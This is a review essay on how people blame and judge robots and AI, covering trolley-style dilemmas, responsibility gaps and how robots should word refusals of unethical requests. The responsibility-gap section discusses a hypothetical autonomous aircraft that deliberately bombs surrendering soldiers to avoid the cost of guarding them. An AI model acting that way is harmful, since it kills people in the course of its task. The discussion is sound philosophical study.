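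Other evidence makes it unlikely that people think robots have a special duty to save the most lives. People did not blame the AI in the military story more for one decision than for the other, as they should have if they believed in such a duty and agreed about which decision would save more lives. *Innocence over utilitarianism* provides stronger evidence from eight experiments with 3,752 participants. A rescuer had to save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. People judged a robot more favourably for saving the innocent victim, and the same result appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people. Laakasuo, who describes the accident as one at sea caused by two drunk people, says that participants did not judge a human lifeguard more harshly for either choice. Here people demanded that a robot, but not a human, favour the innocent over the greater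 number.

Malle and his colleagues favour the explanation that people find it easier to simulate and justify a human's decision than a machine's. This would account for the results in both the mine and the war scenarios. Participants can put themselves in the place of a repairman who can't bring himself to kill, or a pilot who obeys an order, so they blame each of them less for that choice. They have no such insight into a machine, so its decision changes their judgement less. This account also fits the reasons participants give. Apart from those who reject the premise, most people judge humans and machines by the same criteria, such as how many people live or die and whether the agent had a choice. In three studies of other norm violations, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, likewise found that people blamed both humans and machines.

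Sympathy with humans and different assumptions about minds are hard to separate as explanations of the difference, because a repairman's refusal is easy to justify partly because people assume he feels horror. A simple version of the second explanation, that people blame robots differently because they think robots have less of a mind, fits the results poorly. The Japanese participants credited robots with more feeling than the Americans did (3.45 against 2.17 on a ten-point scale) and with more ability to think and control themselves (7.28 against 5.96), yet both groups showed the same pattern of blame. However, these ratings were of robots in general, not of what was happening inside this robot as the train approached.

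Researchers could tell participants what the agent was thinking. If the story said that both the repairman and the robot refrained because they "could not accept causing a death", and the robot still received more blame, then participants' assumptions about its thoughts would not explain the difference. Two papers suggest that such details matter. Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) found that people credited a robot with more moral knowledge if its backstory mentioned emotional capacities. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports seven experiments on stories with good and bad outcomes. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, people held it more responsible for bad outcomes than for good ones. When the researchers removed those terms, people held it more responsible for good outcomes instead. But the researchers also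 clarified the question about responsibility at the same time, so removing the mental terms may not fully explain the change.

### Everyday norms and special roles

Many more robots will have to decide how close to stand to a stranger than will have to choose who dies. Yet Komatsu and colleagues noted in 2021 that all but a few studies of how people judge robots had concentrated on dilemmas. The exceptions suggest that people apply ordinary norms to robots fairly readily. In one study that they cite, about two thirds of people held a robot morally accountable for a mild violation during a social interaction. According to research that Laakasuo reviews, the more human a robot looks, the more people expect it to respect personal space as a human would and to show empathy.

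People seem to hold machines to stricter versions of some norms. Laakasuo cites a study in which people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, even though the circumstances and consequences were identical. People accepted both human and robot nurses who disobeyed an order that might violate a patient's autonomy, so they did not object to machines making decisions in general. A hospital robot could therefore follow the nurses' norms perfectly and still do something that patients consider forbidden for a robot.

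Privacy may be similar. A human waiter who overhears an argument will probably forget most of it by the end of his shift, but a robot waiter may have recorded it. Neither should listen in, but customers could reasonably demand this more strongly of the robot. Pepper's rule against capturing images in bathrooms concerns a human visitor only when they are holding a camera, whereas a robot that navigates by sight has its camera on all the time. People might demand politeness less strongly of robots, since a customer has less reason to feel snubbed when a robot fails to greet them. These are guesses about what people would say and need to be tested. Views on honesty would need the same kind of test, because some people might see a robot's false statement as a lie and others might see it as a malfunction.

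A robot's role can create obligations too. Scheutz and Malle describe a self-driving car that must either hit a pedestrian, endanger its own driver or swerve into oncoming traffic. The car has to consider its driver's safety and perhaps put it first, which a robot standing at the roadside would have no reason to do. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but would rather ride in one that protects them. According to *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, several studies suggest that people want human drivers and autonomous vehicles to make similar choices in such accidents.

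A robot's rank also affects how much people blame it. Gall and Stanton had 31 people play a simple air-traffic game with an artificial teammate, which appeared as a subordinate, a peer or a superior and looked either human or mechanical. Players followed its recommendations more often, and took more of the blame for failures themselves, when it looked human and had a low rank. Earlier studies that they review found that people blamed robot supervisors more than robot peers or subordinates. People judge one another similarly, expecting more of those in charge. With only 31 players, though, the result needs repeating before anyone uses it to decide what rank to give a robot.

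### What a designer can learn from a runaway train

In the story of the chute, people blamed the robot more than a human for refraining, but they blamed the robot much more for acting (42.4) than for refraining (23.7). A robot designed only to avoid blame would therefore leave the chute shut and let four miners die. So the experiments do not show that a robot should divert the train to avoid blame.

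Avoiding blame is a poor goal. Malle and Scheutz found that people rated agents as more trustworthy, reliable, intelligent and likeable when the agents diverted the train. This was true even of the human, whom people blamed more for diverting it. So a company that wants people to trust its robot and a lawyer who wants nobody to blame it could want the robot to make different decisions.

The answers about permissibility do not give the designer a rule either, because participants split almost evenly over opening the chute. The stories also leave out most of what would make the decision hard in practice. The robot in the mine knows that the brakes have failed, that the wall will kill all four miners and that the man on the side rail will not step aside. A real robot would have only estimates of these things, and people might blame it for acting on a bad one. Participants also have to imagine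 a robot that can weigh conflicting reasons and choose between them, which Komatsu and colleagues said in 2021 existing robots could not do. People's ideas of robots will probably change as they meet more of them. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and found that people's perception of moral agency in machines varied with the machine's appearance and behaviour, with culture and with the age of the person judging.

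These methods would be more useful if researchers asked about the robot's actual job. When they ask a community for a robot's initial norms, they could ask each question twice, once about a nurse and once about a robot that assists the nurse, and look for norms on which the answers differ. Few people rejected the permissibility question, which suggests that most would be willing to answer. If the designers of a hospital robot asked only about nurses, they would learn when a nurse may medicate a patient by force, but they might never discover that patients do not want the robot to do it at all.

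## Do people blame robots, and is the blame fitting?

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had a robot cheat people out of $20, so participants had something to lose, unlike people who read a story about a runaway train. Forty undergraduates each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that asked for a handshake, talked about bonsai trees and then ran a scavenger hunt. Anyone who found seven objects in two minutes would win the money. The researchers made the hunt so easy that everyone found at least seven, but Robovie always announced a count of five. A researcher secretly operated the robot from elsewhere, and no experimenter was in the room when it announced the count.

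Most of the students argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In interviews afterwards, 65% held it morally accountable to some degree. The students held it less accountable than a person who did the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that kept their change.

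The interviews may have pushed up that figure. They lasted 50 minutes, more than three times as long as the encounter, and *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) shows that they also covered Robovie's feelings, its free will and whether it could be a friend. Such long questioning could lead someone to take the idea of an accountable robot more seriously. The comparison with the vending machine is also uneven, because the vending machine only malfunctioned, while Robovie contradicted the students. Ackerman, in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, quotes it as telling a student, "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that." The accusations of lying are better evidence than the interviews, since the students made them before any interviewer had mentioned blame.

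### Less blame than a person, but rarely none

Machines have also broken norms outside the laboratory. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, based their study on seven events from the news, such as an AI judge of a beauty contest choosing mostly light-skinned winners. They varied whether the event included the violation and whether participants learned about the AI's algorithm. Only 43.5% of those who read about a violation were sure that one had occurred. Including the violation raised participants' ratings of how wrongly the AI had acted, but not their ratings of the organisation, the programmer or the users.

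This result is odd, because a contest judge of this kind learns its preferences from material that people chose. But the result concerns only the increase in the ratings, so it does not show that people considered the organisation innocent. They might have given the organisation the same rating with or without the violation.

Findings from other studies differ on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Meier and colleagues found that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and that this difference was the same for humans and machines. *Good Robots, Bad Robots*, which combined an online survey with a smaller laboratory study of live responses, also suggests that people may judge behaviour the same way whether a human or a machine does it. The review *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* concludes that people tend to blame an AI more when it causes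 harm.

In the largest synthesis, however, people attributed less responsibility to an artificial partner than to a human partner who performed equally well. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies and found a medium-sized difference. People also credited the artificial partner with less capacity for intentional action, but their trust in it was not reliably lower.

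This preprint alone isn't enough to settle the question. It covers only people who dealt with the partner themselves or imagined doing so, not people judging a stranger's robot. It also measures responsibility, which includes credit for good outcomes as well as blame for bad ones. But its findings point in the same direction as those of Kahn and colleagues, and as the average in most of the blame experiments that let people reject the idea of blaming a machine.

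Some apparent exceptions may come from combining blame for the machine with blame for the people behind it. Gall and Stanton describe two studies of car crashes that seem to conflict. In one, people blamed an autonomous car less than a human driver for an equally serious accident. In the other, they judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it, and thought the victims deserved more compensation. But the second study presented the automation together with its designers, and participants in the first blamed the manufacturer and the government more than they blamed a human driver. Both results would follow if people blamed the car less than a human driver but blamed its makers much more than the driver.

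### How people divide the blame

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this kind of division with a story about a war crime. They analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for the others it was EMEX2, an AI system able to make its own decisions. All participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was, then how responsible the pilot and the general were.

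People saw the bombing as about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, and held the general more responsible if he had sent the AI. The table gives each difference as *d*, the difference divided by the spread of individual answers.

| | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less responsibility for an AI pilot than for a human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
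| More responsibility for a general who sent an AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Whether the pilot was human made no significant difference to the average of the pilot's and general's ratings. Roughly speaking, the responsibility that people took away from the pilot went to the general. EMEX2's average responsibility rating was still above the middle of the scale overall, although not reliably so in Japan.

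In Kneer and Christen's results, people hold a commander who works with an autonomous system more responsible than one who sends a human pilot, although Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse the commander who uses the system. That commander does escape the full responsibility of a human pilot who drops the bomb himself, which might appeal to a commander who wanted the soldiers dead. Kneer and Christen also cite experiments by Feier and colleagues, in which superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a person.

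People seem to divide blame differently when a human and a machine decide together. *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?* used four real cases in which an AI had produced a harmful outcome. According to Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, participants found less fault with humans who had made the decision with an AI than with humans who had made it alone. Sharing a decision with anyone might have this effect. Meier and colleagues found in the last of their three studies that blaming one agent reduced the blame for the other, whichever of them was the machine.

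People who work with a machine can also be biased in their own favour. In Gall and Stanton's air-traffic game, players rated how much their artificial teammate was to blame after each mission. The ratings averaged about 2.7 out of 7 on easy missions and 3.7 on hard ones, even though the teammate gave wrong recommendations at the same rate on both. The difference could be partly fair, since a wrong recommendation may do more damage when there are more aircraft to guide. Players also blamed a human-looking superior more than a human-looking subordinate. This is weaker evidence about rank than it seems, because players rated the two almost identically when asked whether each was a leader or a follower.

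### Perceived minds and convenient scapegoats

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave early Covid vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, while some administrators and remote workers were on the list to receive them. Its leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to a complex algorithm. Some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks." Joo uses the case in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* to ask whether people who see a mind in a machine blame its owners less.

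In the first of Joo's studies, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program labelling Black people as gorillas. They divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated how much of a mind the AI had, on a seven-point scale. For each extra point, they gave the AI 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 points less. The shares of the programmer and the government did not change reliably.

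The company's share of the blame fell partly because shares have to add up to 100%, so anyone who gives more to the AI must give less to somebody else. That constraint doesn't explain why the reduction went mainly to the company, the party with the most to gain from a scapegoat.

Joo then ran two experiments to test whether perceiving a mind in an AI causes people to blame it. In one, some participants read that the vaccine program was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog, while others read only that it was an AI program. The description raised the average rating of the program's mind from 2.31 to 3.03. Joo reports that across the two experiments, people who perceived more of a mind were more likely to blame the AI. But such an unusual biography might have other effects, such as making the program seem like a colleague. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in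 Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* tested a more ordinary change of wording, in a story where an adviser on a healthcare platform gave wrong medical advice that cost a user money. Describing the AI in human rather than mechanical terms made no significant difference by itself.

An agent's knowledge matters too, as the path model of blame would predict. Kneer and Stuart gave 513 people a story in which a human, a group or an AI knowingly risked causing substantial harm. Kneer and Christen cite this work as evidence that people regard an AI as capable of recklessness, which could explain why they blame it. They also suggest that people might talk about a machine's intentions as shorthand, without believing that it has any.

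Autonomy, the ability to act without human input, is another feature that Bigman and colleagues expect to make people hold a machine responsible, according to Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*. But a machine needs little autonomy for people to hold it partly responsible. Neuroscience News also reports a study of drivers with AI assistants, in which participants called the assistant a mere tool yet held it partly responsible for successes and failures. They did not hold a navigation instrument without AI responsible in this way.

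*The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which people were less willing to blame an AI for a bad outcome than for a neutral one. Stuart and Kneer's explanation is that when real harm occurs, people look for a human who can be held responsible.

### Is there always somebody who can answer for it?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that sometimes there isn't. The story of EMEX2 comes from his example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too costly. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. Kneer and Christen set out the general form of his argument, which is roughly this:

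1. A self-learning, autonomous system cannot be morally responsible for what it does.
2. In some cases, nobody can justly hold its programmer, user or owner responsible either.
3. Therefore, such a system can do harm for which nobody is responsible.

This is the *responsibility gap*. Sparrow supports the first premise by arguing that a responsible agent must be one that others could punish, that punishment requires suffering, and that machines can't suffer. The second rests on the principle that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control. A driver who has her car checked regularly is not to blame for the damage if a wheel comes off. Andreas Matthias had earlier applied the principle to machines that learn, because their behaviour changes in ways their makers can't predict. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving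 home. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, since a just war requires that somebody be responsible for the deaths.

John Danaher adds a claim about psychology:

1. Autonomous systems can do harm for which nobody is responsible.
2. When an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them.
3. Therefore, people will sometimes want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it.

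Danaher calls this the *retribution gap*. He fears that people will punish a programmer who took every precaution, or blame the robot while a careless manufacturer goes free. Manufacturers could deliberately encourage that mistake. If courts keep refusing to punish anyone, people might also lose faith in the law.

Kneer and Christen consider Danaher's psychological claim confirmed because their participants assigned the human and AI team as much responsibility as the all-human team. That conclusion goes beyond their data. They asked participants how responsible each party was but gave them no chance to punish anyone. A participant could think EMEX2 "morally responsible" without wishing to see it suffer. Joo cites earlier work in which people were more inclined to punish an AI if they thought it more capable of thinking and planning, so some people do seem to have that wish. But the experiments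 by Feier and colleagues point to a different danger from Danaher's, that people may punish the humans in charge too little.

Several philosophers, including Johannes Himmelreich and Peter Königs, deny that responsibility gaps exist. Sven Nyholm argues that the people in charge of an autonomous system are its supervisors, and that supervisors are sometimes responsible for harm done by those they supervise. The path model may explain why. A general may be unable to predict what an autonomous aircraft will do, but he can foresee that it will be unpredictable, and he decides whether to launch it. If he could and should have kept it on the ground, he is to blame in the same way as someone who lets a dangerous dog off its lead in a playground.

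This reply makes the general guilty only of taking a reckless risk, which is a lesser wrong than massacring prisoners. And if the engineers tested the aircraft thoroughly and nothing suggested that it would do such a thing, neither they nor the general did anything wrong. A critic of the gap can say that the bombing was then a terrible accident, like the wheel coming off. Sparrow would answer that the aircraft chose to do it. But the more its behaviour resembles a real choice, made for reasons it understood, the less obvious it is that the aircraft cannot be responsible. If its "reasons" are only a way of describing a calculation that went wrong, nobody chose the massacre and it was an accident. So it is hard to hold both of Sparrow's premises about the same machine, although a machine could conceivably be sophisticated enough to choose and still be unable to suffer.

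Institutions can also take on duties that don't depend on anybody's guilt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish *culpability*, which is deserving blame, from *accountability*, which includes being able to explain what happened, and *active responsibility*, which is the duty to make sure that technology serves the right goals. A hospital whose robot injures a patient can explain the injury, compensate her and change how it uses the robot, even if no employee was at fault. She may still feel that somebody deserves punishment, as Danaher describes, but she will have somebody to turn to. Others, such as Simpson and Müller, accept that responsibility gaps may exist but argue that a technology's benefits can outweigh them.

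None of this helps much if people direct their complaints at the wrong party. In Shank and DeSanti's study, a violation made people judge the AI as more wrong but did not change their ratings of the organisation. A hospital that accepts responsibility would have to say so clearly, because patients may not otherwise think to hold it responsible.

### Can a robot owe anybody anything?

Suppose a hospital robot enters a room without knocking while a nurse is washing a patient, and the patient says, "You should have knocked." If she said this to a porter, she would mean that he owed it to her to knock. She might mean less when speaking to the robot. People also say that a clock should show the right time, even though a slow clock hasn't wronged anyone.

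People who think a robot cannot owe anything usually argue that it cannot feel guilty, suffer punishment or answer a demand. The argument from guilt has some psychological support, because guilt is one of the main reasons people make amends. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people credit AI systems with a moderate ability to plan and act but little ability to feel. In Joo's first study, the belief that an AI could feel or had a personality predicted a larger share of responsibility than the belief that it could plan and decide (4.1 percentage points per scale point, compared with 1.0). So ordinary people may also connect responsibility with feeling.

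But people can owe things without feeling guilty. A man who borrows money and never thinks about it again still has to repay it. Even the capacity for guilt isn't required, since companies lack it and still owe wages, refunds and compensation. The comparison with robots is limited, though, because a company has directors who can feel guilty on its behalf and money to pay with. The robot in the hospital has neither, unless the hospital's directors and money count as its own.

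Punishment is also a doubtful requirement. Communities can uphold norms without punishing anybody, so having an obligation can't simply mean being liable to punishment. Sparrow's argument also assumes that punishment means making wrongdoers suffer as they deserve. If its purpose is to change behaviour, a robot that learns from a penalty might count as punishable. Taking the robot off the ward would protect the patients, but it would be more like withdrawing a faulty lift from service than sending someone to prison.

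Malle and Scheutz see blame as a way to regulate an agent that considers the blame when making later choices. This does not require the agent to feel guilt or have free will. They also think people could sometimes be justified in attributing norms and the other parts of moral competence to a robot. On this view, the patient's complaint makes sense if the robot has a norm about knocking, recognises that it broke the norm, and knocks next time.

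One objection to the functional view is that blame can be useful without being deserved. Shouting at a colleague for someone else's mistake may make her more careful, but it is still unfair. For blame to be fitting, then, the robot would have to respond to the grounds for it, not just change its behaviour. If the patient is right that it didn't knock, it should knock at other doors too, including those of patients who never complain. If it did knock and she didn't hear, it should be able to say so and leave its norm as it was. A robot that changes its behaviour after every complaint, true or false, doesn't meet this requirement.

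A robot that passed this test would, in effect, be able to answer a demand. It is harder to establish whether the robot recognised the patient's *right* to make the demand. One sign would be that it gave her complaint more weight than one from a visitor who simply enjoyed seeing it knock. If a robot did all this reliably, it would be reasonable to criticise it sincerely, but it would not follow that the robot deserved to suffer. Much of the disagreement about blaming robots comes from using "blame" to mean both sincere criticism and the belief that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer.

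Current systems would not reliably pass this test. The planners in *NormAct* often broke rules that were in their instructions, and a language model does not retain such a rule once it is removed from its instructions. If the patient reproached the robot on Monday, it could have no record of the conversation on Tuesday. Her complaint would then have to reach the hospital or the manufacturer, which can make a lasting change. For now, it is more accurate to say that the hospital, rather than the robot, owes it to her to make sure the robot knocks.

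Blame between people relies on the same person being there afterwards to do better, and this may not hold for robots. If a manufacturer installs the same software in a thousand robots, a complaint about one might lead to changes in all of them. An update might also replace the program that made the mistake with one that never has.

### Demanding things of each other

A norm exists only if enough members of a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. In a queue, people must wait their turn and are entitled to object when somebody pushes in. A robot belongs to the community in this sense only if it can both make such demands and be subject to them.

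People seem quite ready to make demands of robots. The students who argued with Robovie expected it to count honestly, as they would have expected of a person. People are less ready to accept that they owe a machine the same in return. Giroux and colleagues asked 303 people to imagine leaving a shop and noticing that they had paid $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. On a scale from 1 to 7, their intention to report the error averaged 5.60 for a human cashier, 5.03 for an AI checkout and 4.48 for an ordinary self-checkout machine. An earlier study of 128 people, which used a restaurant bill, gave a similar result: the average was 5.00 for a waitress and 4.12 for an AI system. In a third study, of 147 people, those who thought of AI as more human were somewhat more likely to report the shop's error.

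The shop loses the same amount in each version, but people apparently think they owe the debt to whoever served them. They expected to feel less guilty about keeping the money when no human had made the mistake, though they thought the shop was no less likely to find out. Giroux and colleagues conclude that the weaker guilt explains the weaker intention. But participants rated their guilt after stating their intention, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match, and none had real money at stake. Across many studies, Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency for people to behave less generously and less morally towards artificial partners, for example by sharing less money with them in economic games.

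A robot can still make demands in a limited way. A library robot that asks a reader to be quiet does more than a sign on the wall, since it has to judge who is too loud and whether they have a good reason. But it asks on behalf of the other readers. If all of them came to think that quiet conversation was fine, and only the robot still asked for silence, the library would no longer have a norm of silence, just a machine with an outdated rule. If a single reader still objected to the talking, the others might overrule her, but they would have to consider her objection, because the noise disturbs her.

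The same reasoning applies to counting who follows a norm. Suppose ten delivery robots queue in a coffee shop while most of the human customers push in. An observer who counted the robots could conclude that queueing is prevalent, although the robots' behavior shows only what their programmers chose. A new robot that learned from the scene would copy other machines in following a norm that most of the people there ignored.

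## What should a robot say when it, or someone else, breaks a norm?

A library robot that asks a reader to be quiet is objecting to someone else's behavior, but people can also ask a robot to break a norm itself. Suppose Owen asks an office robot to read out his colleague Ruth's private messages while she is at lunch. If the robot says nothing, Owen may conclude that his request was fine and the robot didn't hear it. A question such as "This week's or last week's?" can also make the request seem fine, because it suggests that the robot is willing to read at least some of the messages.

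### How a question can weaken a norm

Many robots would ask something like this even if their designers had taught them to respect privacy. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) explains that dialogue systems usually ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before any moral reasoning begins. In the paper's example, a person tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot asks which Sean. Even if the robot then refuses to punch that Sean, it has implied that it might have punched the other one.

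Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, tested whether such questions also change people's own views. Forty-seven online workers read about a robot in front of two important laboratory computers and rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one. They then imagined telling it to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the right. When they rated it again, the average rose from 2.38 to 3.83, or about 0.7 of the spread of individual answers. They also became more confident that the robot would obey (from 4.15 to 5.17). The Bayes factor for the change in their own views was 1,069, meaning the data were about a thousand times more likely if the question raised ratings than if it did not.

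This experiment had no comparison group, so the rise could have come from answering the same question twice. Jackson and Williams therefore showed people videos in which a person told a Pepper robot either to knock over a computer or to inspect it, and Pepper asked "which one?" both times. They again concluded that the exchange about knocking over a computer weakened people's view of the norm. But the person's order differed between the videos, and hearing somebody calmly order a robot to knock over a computer might itself suggest that nobody needs the computer any more. To isolate the robot's influence, researchers would have to keep the order the same and vary only the reply.

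As a remedy, Jackson and Williams propose in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* that a robot check every possible meaning of an ambiguous request against its norms before it replies. The office robot would then find that it may not read any week's messages to Owen. It could still ask "Did Ruth ask you to check her messages?", because that question is about his permission and does not suggest that the robot is ready to read them.

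A robot's open objections can influence what people do. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which people told a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of coloured cans. Participants had just watched it finish building the red tower. When they told it to knock that one down, it protested and eventually acted distressed. It gave in after three repeated requests, but between a third and a half of the participants stopped before then. They may have stopped out of pity, though, without changing their minds about whether knocking down the tower was acceptable.

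### Matching the refusal to the violation

Refusing a request can embarrass the person who made it. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory explains this in terms of *face*, the public self-image that people want to protect. *Positive face* is the wish for other people's approval, and *negative face* is the wish to act freely. A *face threat* is anything said or done that damages either. If the robot tells Owen that his request is wrong, it threatens his positive face by disapproving of what he wants and his negative face by getting in his way.

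In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) propose that the face threat of a refusal should be proportional to the severity of the violation. A robot that refuses too harshly is rude, and one that refuses too gently may seem to condone the request. They tested this with 58 online workers, who watched videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. While one student was out of the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper either asked whether the student should really be requesting this or said that the request was wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

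People clearly found it too harsh to rebuke someone for wanting a hint, and this was the only combination that clearly made Pepper less likeable. Evidence was weaker that the gentle question was not harsh enough in the wallet case. Jackson and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of gentleness, but this follows only if the main aim is a likeable robot.

The experiment also kept each request the same while varying the reply, as a test of the robot's influence on norms should. The reply made no difference to how permissible people thought it would be for Pepper to comply. Jackson and colleagues suspect this is because neither reply implied that Pepper might comply, unlike the question about which computer to destroy. The result is encouraging for gentle refusals, but it also means that the rebuke did not measurably strengthen the norm.

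### Can a robot calculate a proportionate reply?

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, tried to turn the principle into a formula, mainly to find out what makes it difficult. They score a reply by its moral benefit minus its social cost:

moral benefit = sum over listeners of (|actual severity − severity the listener believes| − |actual severity − severity the reply conveys|)

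social cost = sum over listeners of (how much the violator cares about looking good to that listener × face threat of the reply)

A reply has a moral benefit if it brings the listeners' view of the violation, including the violator's own, closer to the truth. It is socially harmful if it embarrasses the violator in front of people whose opinions the violator values.

Owen's request could be more or less serious. In a mild version, a courier's message about the team's parcel appears on Ruth's phone and he asks the robot to read it out. In a moderate version, he wants to know what she has told a friend about him. In a severe version, he wants her messages to her doctor so that he can use them to block her promotion. Suppose the severity of these requests is 3, 6 and 9 out of 10, and that Owen and one bystander both put it at 2 each time. A gentle, a firm and a harsh reply convey severities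 of 3, 6 and 9 and have face threats of 1, 3 and 5. How much Owen cares about looking good is 0.5 for each listener. With these invented numbers, the replies score as follows:

| Request | Gentle reply | Firm reply | Harsh reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | −7 | −15 |
| Moderate | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| Severe | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The matching reply scores highest every time. But if Owen cares four times as much about his image, the scores for the severe request become −2, −4 and −6, and the robot should reply gently. A robot that followed this formula would reply more gently to people who care more about their image. Wen and Williams also consider an extra penalty for conveying the wrong severity. Giving this penalty any weight above one third would make the harsh reply best again, but someone has to choose the weight.

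Wen and Williams identify several other problems. Ten extra witnesses add more embarrassment to an audience of two than to one of 102. Correcting the violator may be more important than correcting a bystander. Bystanders who have done the same thing without knowing it was wrong may feel embarrassed too. Ruth might be grateful to the robot for defending her, or might feel that it made her look unable to defend herself. Confucian ethics treats shame as part of moral growth, so some embarrassment could be good for Owen. But a robot that gave this too much weight might look for chances to shame people in public.

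The formula also assumes that listeners believe whatever severity the reply conveys. The wallet experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since people who heard the rebuke did not judge the request more serious than people who heard the gentle question did.

### Which kinds of politeness suit a robot?

People soften criticism in ways that may sound odd from a machine. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, had 31 members of a university community play Riley, who is building a circuit with a colleague called Sam and a robot. While Sam was out of the room, Riley asked the robot for Sam's payment code, asked it to take five minutes off their recorded time, invited it to agree that Sam was unqualified, or asked it to play a harmless prank on him. Participants heard four replies to each request:

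- a blunt one: "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
- a formal one, which apologised and added that "on this team, we don't ask such things".
- a familiar one, which called Riley "friend" and asked, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?"
- a vague one: "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment online with 200 people, who each watched four short videos instead of talking to the robot. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, on a scale where 7 is best.

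| Reply | Effective, 2024 | Effective, 2026 | Appropriate, 2024 | Appropriate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.11 | 5.76 |
| Formal | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.85 | 6.14 |
| Familiar | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
| Vague | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.62 | 5.14 |

In both studies, people preferred the two direct replies. Mott and colleagues recommend that a robot be blunt about violations with material consequences, such as cheating, and formal about social ones, such as insults, but never familiar or vague. They call this *bounded proportionality*.

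The second study supports replying directly more than it supports switching between the blunt and formal replies. In 2024, the best reply depended partly on the request. The blunt reply was about as appropriate as the formal one when Riley wanted Sam's payment code (5.77 versus 5.87), but less appropriate when Riley insulted Sam (4.45 versus 5.68). In 2026, there was evidence against such a pattern for effectiveness, and the evidence on whether it held for appropriateness was inconclusive. Mott and colleagues take this to mean that people prefer bounded proportionality whatever the violation. But if the best reply does not depend on the request, the robot could always use the formal reply, since people found it about as effective as the blunt one and more appropriate. The remaining argument for the blunt reply is that people thought it came closest to the harshness the requests deserved.

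The preference for directness may also depend on these particular sentences. The vague reply contains no refusal, and one online participant complained that nobody could tell whether it meant yes or no. A familiar reply with a clear refusal, such as "Sorry, my friend, I can't give you that", might have done better.

### Requests that are both wrong and impossible

If Ruth's phone is locked, the robot could truthfully tell Owen that it can't open her messages. But he might take this to mean that it would read them if it could. If it says only that reading them is wrong, he might think it can get into the phone.

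Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked 97 Americans what a robot should say in such cases. Participants watched videos in which someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. The researchers had explained that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible. Participants then chose between four refusals, for three requests each:

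| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| Only that the action would be wrong | 132 |
| That it would be wrong and that the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| Only that the robot would probably fail | 13 |
| None | 20 |

People therefore wanted the moral reason in 89% of cases, and this did not depend on how wrong or difficult the action was. They disagreed about adding the practical reason. Some thought it weakened the moral one, since how well a robot can aim should not decide whether it throws coffee at somebody. Others wanted to know what the robot could do, or hoped the practical reason would make the requester stop asking. The participants already knew the robot's abilities, so they had little use for the practical reason. More people might want to hear it in an office where they don't know what the robot can do.

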